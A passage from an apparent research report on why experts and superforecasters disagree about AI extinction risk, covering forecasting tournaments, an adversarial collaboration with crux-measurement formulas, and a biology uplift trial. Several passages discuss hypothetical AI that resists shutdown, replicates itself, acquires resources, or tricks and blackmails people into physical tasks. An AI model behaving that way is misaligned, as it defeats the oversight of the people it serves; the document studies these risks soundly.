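The groups' forecasts for particular routes to disaster were even closer, and the superforecasters' were sometimes higher. The experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that each killed at least 1,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 0.68. The experts' median for biological weapons attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, below the superforecasters' figure. Yet the experts gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts had another route in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen. The experts may also have expected most of the danger after 2050. In any of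 these cases, participants could agree about everything they discussed in detail without addressing the source of their disagreement.

### Why the disagreement is a puzzle

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people cannot "agree to disagree". Suppose two people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and have a common prior, meaning that they would give every event the same probability if they had the same information. If their current estimates for some event are common knowledge (each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on), those estimates must be equal, even if the two people have not revealed the evidence behind them.

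People can share evidence by exchanging only their probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob both start by giving an event a 50% chance. Ann privately learns something four times as likely if the event will happen than if it won't, and moves to 80%. Bob privately learns something twice as likely if the event won't happen, and moves to 33%. When they exchange these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both multiply the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 4 and by ½, and arrive at 2 to 1, or 67%.

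For the general proof, let C be the set of situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. We can divide C according to what Ann might have learned, and her estimate is the same in every part, say a. The probability of the event given C is an average of these estimates, so it must also be a. If we instead divide C according to what Bob might have learned, the same reasoning shows that the probability given C is his estimate, b. With a common prior, there is only one such probability, so a equals b.

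Tournament participants could see each other's estimates and read the reasons behind them. They still disagreed, so at least one of the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem must have failed, and each proposed explanation implies that a different condition failed.

### Different starting points

The experts and superforecasters may have had different priors about how dangerous the world is. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests they held a general view of whether societies are fragile or resilient. The asteroid question is consistent with this explanation, because a good record of past events limits how much such a view can affect estimates.

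Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the effects of advanced AI than about when it would arrive. Experts expected a system that met the organisers' definition of advanced AI in 2046, and superforecasters expected one in 2060. But experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The assumption removed much of the disagreement about timing, but the experts' median was still six times as high.

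Karger points out that the correlation between risk estimates could instead come from a single belief about AI. Someone who expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build, or nuclear war more likely, will give high estimates for AI, biological and nuclear risks alike. Forecasters would then be disagreeing about causes, which evidence could in principle settle. We cannot tell from the tournament's data whether this or general pessimism explains the correlation, but either fits the results better than a mere failure to exchange information.

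### Distrust of the other side

An estimate is not evidence to someone who thinks its author is a poor judge. In Gürçay and colleagues' model, people who expect most of the group to do worse than themselves barely move towards its median. Some participants felt this way. Karger recalls an expert who relied on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives personal estimates of existential risks. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the exchange made no progress. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

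Neither group had a record that justified such confidence about AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups about equally accurate on the short-range questions that have since resolved. But participants did not know this in 2022, and someone who thinks long-range questions need a different skill could reasonably ignore it now. Organisers could test this explanation by asking participants beforehand how accurate they expect the other group to be, and checking whether those who expect greater accuracy move further towards its forecasts.

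### Too little time on AI

Critics of the tournament argued that participants had to think about too many risks to examine any of them properly. Several participants agreed. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for comments and had forgotten the details by the time they came. Another said that the experts and superforecasters met only after months had passed, and that nobody was required to post in the forum. A third wished they could have called people to talk through their assumptions. Karger read the conversations as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing". Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debate more structure.

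These complaints explain why much of the discussion was poor, but they explain the lasting disagreement less convincingly. If lack of effort were the main cause, the most active participants should have changed their minds more often, but few did. In the follow-up project on AI alone, people spent far longer on the subject and still changed their views little.

### Looking for confirmation

Karger and colleagues favour a psychological explanation. People are more likely to look for evidence that supports their view when they face little risk of an embarrassing error, and forecasts about the year 2100 carry no such risk. If so, people with strong views should be more extreme about the distant future than about the next few years. This was true of the participants most worried about AI, whose long-range forecasts were particularly extreme but whose short-range ones were not. They also overestimated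 how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

That second finding also bears on Aumann's conditions. If the most worried participants overestimated how worried others were, the estimates were not common knowledge. These participants may have felt less pressure to reconsider because they did not realise how unusual their own estimates were.

The first finding is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because a person who honestly expects AI to advance slowly at first and then very fast will also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger similarly points out that exponential growth is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. The theory should also apply to sceptics, who face no more embarrassment about 2100 than anyone else, but their bias would be harder to see. Someone whose estimate is already 0.1% can make it much more extreme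 by lowering it less than a tenth of a percentage point.

These explanations can all be partly true. Different assumptions about how societies respond to new technology best fit the pattern of answers, and distrust and selective reading would help keep those assumptions in place. Lack of time seems the least important, because if it were a major cause, more effort would have brought more agreement.

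### People without a settled view

Members of the public, most of whom have never defended an estimate of extinction risk, changed their answers far more readily. The organisers surveyed several hundred people online alongside the tournament. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. After the organisers showed them eight to ten examples of rare events with known probabilities, the medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause.

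The public's new estimate for AI was 600,000 times lower than its old one, even though nobody had given the public an argument about AI. Four months of argument had only halved the AI experts' estimate. The second version of the question also asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, so the change in format may have contributed. In a later survey the organisers removed the rarest examples, and several people then chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only that extinction seemed very unlikely.

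The survey therefore shows that undecided people's estimates are easy to move, but not that reasons persuade them. It also suggests that part of the gap between experts and superforecasters could come from differences in how they use small probabilities. Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was optimistic about AI but put the chance of extinction at about 15%, which is higher than many people who call themselves worried would say. An employee of the institute expected examples to affect tournament participants much less than the public, because experts had already thought about their estimates and superforecasters were used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this at the time.

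### Whether the exchange of reasons carries over

Reasons that supplied missing information helped Rowe and Wright's laboratory panels and the panel on the Great Barrier Reef. The same happened on some tournament questions, where Karger saw participants concede a point and revise after someone reminded them of a fact they had forgotten. This benefit probably extends to near-term questions about AI and to people new to the subject, but apparently not to estimates of extinction among people with settled views, who had most of the relevant facts and drew different conclusions from them.

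It is unclear whether the prizes helped, because no group argued without them. The prizes rewarded people for persuading others, but nobody earned anything for changing their own mind on questions about 2100. A participant could win by writing well for teammates who already agreed, particularly while the two groups were on separate teams. Reciprocal prediction gave people a reason to study the other side, but they could earn money for their predictions while dismissing everything they had learned.

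Agreement on the probability may also matter less than the organisers expected. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1%. A funder choosing where to spend more money would therefore have received similar advice from either group.

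Participants in the tournament could write as much as they liked, but no facilitator took two people who were not converging and made them work out which belief caused their disagreement. Adding this step would be an obvious choice for anyone who still wants to narrow the gap in the estimates.

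## Joint search for decisive questions

Adversarial collaboration requires opponents to look together for a question whose answer would change their minds, a step the 2022 tournament lacked. Psychologists and economists have used the method since the 1980s, and the Forecasting Research Institute tried it on AI risk in spring 2023.

### The record in science

Isch and colleagues searched for adversarial collaborations in 2022 and wrote to the 87 people behind 18 of them. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects took part in their survey. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

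Many of the complicated answers described learning where each theory applies. One scholar said the experiments had shown when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did. Nobody reported that the results had favoured the other side, and five people complained that their opponents had changed their views less than the evidence required. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind completely, but thought that no result so far had warranted it.

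These figures probably make the method look more effective than it is. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, and the researchers relied on people's memories of their earlier beliefs. The replies are better evidence that opponents can work together. When asked about conflict, respondents most often said there had been none, and 27 of the 29 said they would collaborate again, nine of them only under particular conditions.

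The evidence for adversarial collaboration is also thin, and it comes from disputes that the opponents could test on experimental subjects. The 17 projects that Isch and colleagues name are mostly from psychology and economics. None deals with an environmental or biosecurity dispute, whereas Delphi and IDEA panels have assessed questions about reefs, pests and bioweapons.

### Agreeing on a test but not on its meaning

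Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...*, brought together supporters of three answers: that rigidity is greater on the right, about equal on both sides, or greatest at the extremes.

The opponents listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity. Each opponent rated every measure separately, and the group dropped any that even one member thought was flawed, biased or irrelevant. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. The opponents then tested 26 pairs of political statements and 46 sources of information on about 2,000 people, looking for statements that were fair to both sides and sources that both sides trusted about equally. One pair consisted of the claims that the national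 economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors.

In the main studies, 6,181 people rated the accuracy of such statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. A moderator who had not published in support of any of the three answers analysed the data. In the second study, liberals moved an average of 14.7 points towards the evidence and conservatives 12.8. Across both studies, a person one standard deviation more conservative than another moved at most about one point less, and a person one standard deviation more extreme moved 1 to 1.5 points less.

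All the opponents accepted these numbers but disagreed about what they meant. Those who believed in rigidity on the right could point to a small difference that kept appearing in the same direction, while those who believed in symmetry could reply that one point in a hundred is close to no difference. The team had deliberately not decided in advance how large a difference would matter. In Mellers and colleagues' procedure, each side names beforehand the results that would change its mind, and this dispute is a good argument for doing so.

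### Two months on AI risk

The AI project centred on this question. Rosenberg and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a later version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, with a title that refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration.

The sceptics came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through a wider search.

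Participants debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that participants spent about ten minutes on, and wrote four more that took about an hour each.

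For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if it were. The organisers worked out the estimate for a "no" from these figures:

estimate if no = (current estimate − chance of yes × estimate if yes) / chance of no

#### Who changed their mind, and why

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Those six forecasts fell by a total of 55 percentage points, 38 of which came from three participants who credited the growing attention to AI among governments and the public. One of the three lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%. Another of the three said the change came from thinking more deeply about regulation, which the project may have prompted. Of the other three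 participants, one had learned that the record of species extinctions after humans arrived was less bleak than they had thought, one had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover that humanity survives, and one gave no reason.

Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Apart from that correction, the largest rise in percentage points was from 0.4% to 1.1%. That participant had begun to worry about a period in which AI systems would have growing control over people but not yet clear superiority. Another sceptic raised their forecast only because most people's forecasts were higher. A Delphi panel would produce the same kind of change by showing participants a chart of the answers, without any exchange of reasons.

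#### How well each side knew the other's case

After the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that concerned people saw alignment (making AI pursue the goals its designers intend) as an unsolved technical problem, expected competition to make developers careless, and thought that AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist shutdown (instrumental convergence).

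This is good evidence against the theory that the two sides had never heard each other's arguments. It is weaker evidence that they understood those arguments deeply, because the organisers compared the lists themselves and did not ask participants whether their opponents had understood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants and one sceptic complained that the other group had not.

### Measuring a crux

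A question can matter to one person without helping two people agree, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured the two separately. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn about the disputed event from the answer. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people.

#### Value of information

Let U be an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and let C be a "yes" to the crux question. P(U|C) is the person's probability of U if the answer is yes. The formula is:

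VOI = P(C) × K(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U|not C), P(U))

K(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It comes from the log score, which rates a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the right probability is p, K(p, q) is the score a forecaster can expect to gain by reporting p instead of q.

Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. With base-10 logarithms, K is 0.0536 for a "yes" and 0.0025 for a "no", so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. A crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would have a VOI of 0.2442 for this person, so the crux is about 5% as informative.

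A question's VOI is zero when neither answer would change the estimate. In the data accompanying the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* report, a participant called Eve (all names are aliases) put the risk at 3%. Eve saw a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in serious cyberattacks by 2030, but would still put the risk at 3% if it did.

The most informative question was 5.3% as good as the crystal ball for the median concerned participant and 9.5% as good for the median sceptic. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the best of several dozen quick guesses is likely to look good partly by chance.

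#### Value of discrimination

To measure the disagreement between two people whose estimates are p and q, the organisers added K(p, q) to K(q, p). The sum simplifies to:

disagreement = (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)

The measure of disagreement multiplies the gap in probability by the gap in log odds, so neither scale alone decides the result. VOD is the present disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known. A positive VOD means the answer should bring the two people closer together.

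The best shared crux was whether METR, an AI testing organisation then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would find dangerous autonomous capabilities in AI by the end of 2030. The evaluators would have to conclude that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Some version of this question was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The next best question was the strongest for only seven pairs.

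The organisers illustrate it with the pair with the median result. Blake, the sceptic, gave a positive finding a 15% chance, and Yael, the concerned participant, gave it 31.5%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Disagreement by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Risk if evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
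| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The organisers weighted the two outcomes using the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives a positive finding a 22.17% chance. The expected disagreement is then 0.466, about 5% less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap would shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, which matches a 5.35% cut to 22.7. But that percentage is a reduction on the formula's scale. Averaging the two gaps in points gives 21.67, a fall of about one point, so almost all of the gap would remain by either calculation.

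### Why one question rarely closes a large gap

To be consistent, people who expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction should already have moved it that way. During a call, one sceptic said there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that the forecast must be too low and raised it tenfold.

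Blake and Yael can therefore each expect the gap between them, in percentage points, to narrow only if they expect the other to move. Yael expects almost no change, because by Yael's probabilities the gap will average 22.7 points after the answer, the same as now. Blake expects it to shrink to about 20.9 points, because Blake thinks a reassuring result is more likely than Yael does and that it would lower Yael's estimate. The expected convergence comes mainly from their disagreement about how the tests will turn out.

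Low estimates restrict the possible changes even more. To be consistent, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise that estimate to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to seeing evidence that would raise it to 20%.

Answering a single question could still close a large gap between two people if they disagreed about the answer but agreed about what it would mean. The report gives a hypothetical example in which one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove over 99% of their disagreement. The real participants also disagreed about what the answers would mean, and their dispute rested on several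 beliefs. If two people differ by a factor of four on each of four steps in an argument, their conclusions can differ by a factor of 256, and settling one step would still leave a factor of 64.

### What would change each side's mind

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. The organisers calculated each median separately, so a row does not show any one person's answers.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
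|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk? | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Will major powers be at war for at least a year? | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Will evaluators find dangerous autonomous capabilities? | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
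| Will top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100? | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Will the US government require AI testing before deployment? | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Both sides were most interested in whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may reflect more than loyalty, because if forecasters whose judgement you trust become worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. But it also means that neither side expected to learn much from the other's experts. If the alignment researchers did not become less worried, the gap would probably widen, with one typical pair expected to go from 30 points apart to about 33.

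The sceptics otherwise wanted demonstrations, such as developers shutting down an AI for seeking power, or an AI interfering in an election without being told to. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem would sharply cut the concerned participants' median estimate, to 2%, but would not change the median sceptic's estimate.

Several questions that are popular in public debate turned out to be poor cruxes. Questions about faster economic growth in the United States, compulsory testing and political polarisation over AI had no value of information for the median person in either group. Participants also disagreed about how explosive growth, meaning a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, would affect the risk. Ten thought that such growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four expected no difference. Some argued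 that an economy could grow so fast only if people had learned to control powerful AI, and others argued that such growth would show how powerful AI had become.

#### The autonomy question in late 2026

AI agents in late 2026 are far more capable than anything participants had used in the spring of 2023, so a positive finding about dangerous autonomy is easier to imagine. But being good at long tasks is not enough, because evaluators have to conclude that a model has all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the organisers' wording of the criteria, saying that one version seemed much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

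Most of the expected convergence would come from concerned people worrying less if evaluators find nothing, but that result can't be known before the end of 2030. A positive finding could come at any time, but it would widen the gap between Blake and Yael to 30 points. Within the concerned group, some would worry more after such a finding because dangerous AI had arrived early, while others would worry less because the tests had caught it in time.

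Another of the project's questions already has a positive answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI's agents had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. By the participants' own forecasts, this result should slightly reassure the concerned side and leave the sceptics' views about the same.

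### Agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes, so the organisers asked about severe harm from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10. The answers revealed agreement that had not shown up on the main question.

| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
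|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 5.3 |
| Severe harm by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 1.9 |
| Severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10.0 | 0.4 |

The last row covers more kinds of harm and a longer period than the first. In log odds, the gap narrows mostly because more kinds of harm are included. In percentage points, including them widens the gap, and only the longer period narrows it. "The two sides agree about the long run" is therefore only a partial description of the result, because it leaves out the effect of the added harms.

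The concerned participants expected most of the danger before 2100. The sceptics gave severe harm a 12% chance in the following century and 20% in the eight centuries after that. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also noted that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. Several sceptics found their own estimates alarming. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance.

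Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of the mental tasks that matter to the economy. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

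Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting this long delay. Self-driving cars had shown how the last few difficult tasks can hold a technology back. Robots might lag behind software, and an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of physical resources. Societies might also choose not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance of either outcome by 2100, against 4% for the median concerned participant. Concerned participants replied that AI could speed up its own development, and could pay, trick or blackmail people into doing physical tasks for it.

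The agreement about the next thousand years deserves some caution. Nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead, and two people can both say "about a third" because neither has much idea. It is still useful to know that many sceptics accept that AI could do terrible harm and mainly doubt that it will wipe out humanity this century.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed differences that went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of technological disaster have often failed. Concerned participants started from what happened to many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Both sides thought extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands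 of years would soon disappear, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that humanity would survive alongside something much cleverer than itself.

Teshi, a concerned participant, described how these habits affect the arithmetic. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose each list has four items. If each step towards extinction has a 20% chance, given the steps before it, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If each condition for survival has a 93% chance, the chance of survival is 0.93⁴, or about 75%, which leaves a risk of about 25%. These results are close to the two groups' starting medians, even though none of the eight probabilities looks extreme.

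Two people who reason in these ways can fully understand each other's arguments and still find them irrelevant. When the concerned person asks for the flaw in the argument, the sceptic may answer only that the future is hard to predict. The sceptic may then ask how exactly an AI would kill everyone, and hear only that a cleverer opponent would find a way.

It is less clear that these habits cause the disagreement, since people may choose the list that suits a conclusion they already hold. The project did not test whether the same people would divide the same way over, say, nuclear war or genetic engineering, but its organisers suggest repeating the exercise on other disputes to find out. They also mention personality, since the sceptics met more deadlines and answered emails more fully, but they did not measure it.

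### Objections to the project

The results are hard to generalise because of how the organisers recruited participants. They wanted strong disagreement, so they left out everyone with intermediate views. The sceptics had already spent months in the 2022 tournament without becoming very worried, so they were probably harder to persuade than sceptics in general. The concerned participants came largely through one foundation and the effective altruist community around it, so they may have represented a single school of thought. A project with undecided machine-learning researchers might have found larger changes in opinion.

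With 11 people in each group, one or two different recruits could also have changed the ranking of the questions. The organisers tested this by repeatedly resampling the participants. The concerned group's top questions held up well. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but much of the order below it was noise.

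The median sceptic worked 80 hours in total and the median concerned participant 31, although the organisers asked everyone for 3 to 10 hours a week and paid by the hour. The sceptics also had extra reading on the case for concern and three sessions with outside experts on AI risk. If study alone were enough to change minds, the sceptics should have moved more than the concerned group, but they moved less on either scale. The concerned participants might have moved further if they had spent as long on the sceptics' arguments.

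The most serious objection is that people may not know what would change their minds, which would make the conditional forecasts behind every VOI and VOD unreliable. The organisers asked twice about AI causing two escalating disasters before 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that such disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than if the disasters did not happen. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered them because governments had begun to take an interest.

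### A map of the dispute

Adversarial collaboration in science most often succeeds by finding that each theory holds under certain conditions, so both sides are partly right. The two camps can't both be partly right in this way about whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100. They can only divide the question into smaller ones, as the survey on severe harm did, and find that they agree about some of them.

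Scientists who design a test together also see its results before their project ends, but the AI participants ended with more forecasts, and most of their questions have until 2030 to resolve. Debate alone moved them very little, even though they had moderators, were paid and understood the other side well. For now, the procedure can only show where the two sides disagree, but here it does so in enough detail to be useful. For example, the autonomy question's median value of information for the sceptics becomes about 120 times larger when the organisers replace the sceptics' probability of a positive finding with the concerned group's. The concerned group expects the tests to surprise the sceptics far more than the sceptics themselves expect, and the two sides could bet on that disagreement.

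A funder who wanted to bring the camps closer together by 2030 could use this map to decide which research to support. More theoretical work on alignment might reassure the concerned side but would leave most sceptics unmoved. Tests of dangerous capabilities matter to both sides, if people from each agree on the wording beforehand and write down what they would conclude from each result.

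## Showing disputants new evidence

The participants in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk identified questions that might change their minds, but most of those questions will stay open until 2030. Organisers who want an answer sooner can use an experiment that is already running. Forecasters predict its result, say how each possible result would change their estimate of the risk, and estimate the risk again after seeing the actual one.

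As with cruxes, a consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of these conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone thinks an experiment has a 60% chance of finding that AI doesn't help would-be attackers and a 40% chance of finding that it helps them a lot. They would put the risk at 0.3% after the first result and 0.8% after the second. Their estimate today should be 0.6 × 0.3% + 0.4 × 0.8%, or 0.5%. If the experiment then finds that AI doesn't help, they should lower their estimate to 0.3%. If they stay at 0.5%, they have probably reconsidered what the result means, or they never really knew what would change their mind.

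### Beginners in a laboratory

The fullest trial of this design concerns biological weapons. Many people worry that language models could teach beginners to make a virus, and experts disagree about how much of that skill can be learned only through practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of this question with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025.

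The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three.

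With so few successes, the trial is good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a modest one. In a rough calculation using the best-fitting baseline success rate for each hypothesis, the observed counts are about 39 times as likely if models made no difference as if they increased the success rate fivefold. The counts are only about 2.6 times as likely if models made no difference as if they doubled the rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for much higher success rates, of 18.8% and 40.4%.

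Other measures were more favorable to the models. Among participants with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the rest, and those with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

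### What the forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results were known, to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks. The last column shows the ratio of each group's two medians.

| | Internet only | Internet and models | Implied effect of models |
|---|---|---|---|
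| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 times |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% | – |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

Superforecasters came closest to the real success rates and virologists were furthest away, perhaps because virologists had forgotten how hard their daily work is for a beginner. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, although the groups ranked in the same order in more than three-quarters of the resamples that Parry and colleagues drew.

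The ranking differs for the effect of the models, which matters more for the risk. The virologists' figures imply that models would make success 1.3 times as likely, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters' figures imply that models would double the chance of success, which the trial could not rule out. The result was therefore clear evidence that forecasters had overrated beginners, but much weaker evidence that they had overrated AI.

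### How far the result moved them

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The forecasters therefore disagreed about as widely as the two camps did on AI, although nobody had recruited them for their extreme views.

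Three months later, 65 of them learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six (40%) lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, although Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, six lowered their estimate, eight kept it and one raised it, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

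The median's fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is a change of about 0.4 in log odds, more than either side moved in the 2023 collaboration. There, the concerned group's median fell by 0.3 and the sceptics' median rose by 0.2, after the typical sceptic had worked for 80 hours, whereas reading a trial result takes a few minutes. The comparison only slightly favours evidence over argument, because these forecasters had less at stake than the members of the AI camps. People also tend to give round numbers when they estimate small risks, so a handful of them can shift a median from 0.3% to 0.2%.

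Drop-out could change the median by the same amount. Parry and colleagues give the starting median for all 77 forecasters as 0.3% in their main text. In a footnote, they give it as 0.2% and say that 0.3% is the figure for the 65 who stayed. If the footnote is right, comparing all 77 forecasters' first answers with the remaining 65's second answers would have shown no change.

#### Did the evidence build consensus?

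Parry and colleagues also report that the range of outbreak risk estimates narrowed notably, and conclude that the additional information seemed to build consensus. They do not state the limits of the later range. More importantly, the forecasters had seen each other's predictions as well as the trial's result. In Lorenz and colleagues' Zurich experiment, seeing other people's answers was enough to bring estimates closer together without any new evidence. Twelve people had also left, which would have narrowed the range if they held unusual views.

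The study had no control group to separate these causes. An organiser could randomly assign forecasters to see the result, the other forecasts, both, or neither. With 65 people, each of the four groups would have only about 16, so such a study would need a much larger panel.

Some of the agreement was also bound to happen, because the forecasters had all just read that the 2025 figure for the group with models was 5.2%. Most stayed near that figure when they predicted what a 2026 repeat of the trial would find, and the middle half of their answers for that group lay between 6% and 7.5%. They could agree about the next trial and still disagree about how much a beginner's success in a laboratory adds to the danger of an outbreak.

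#### What they said they would do

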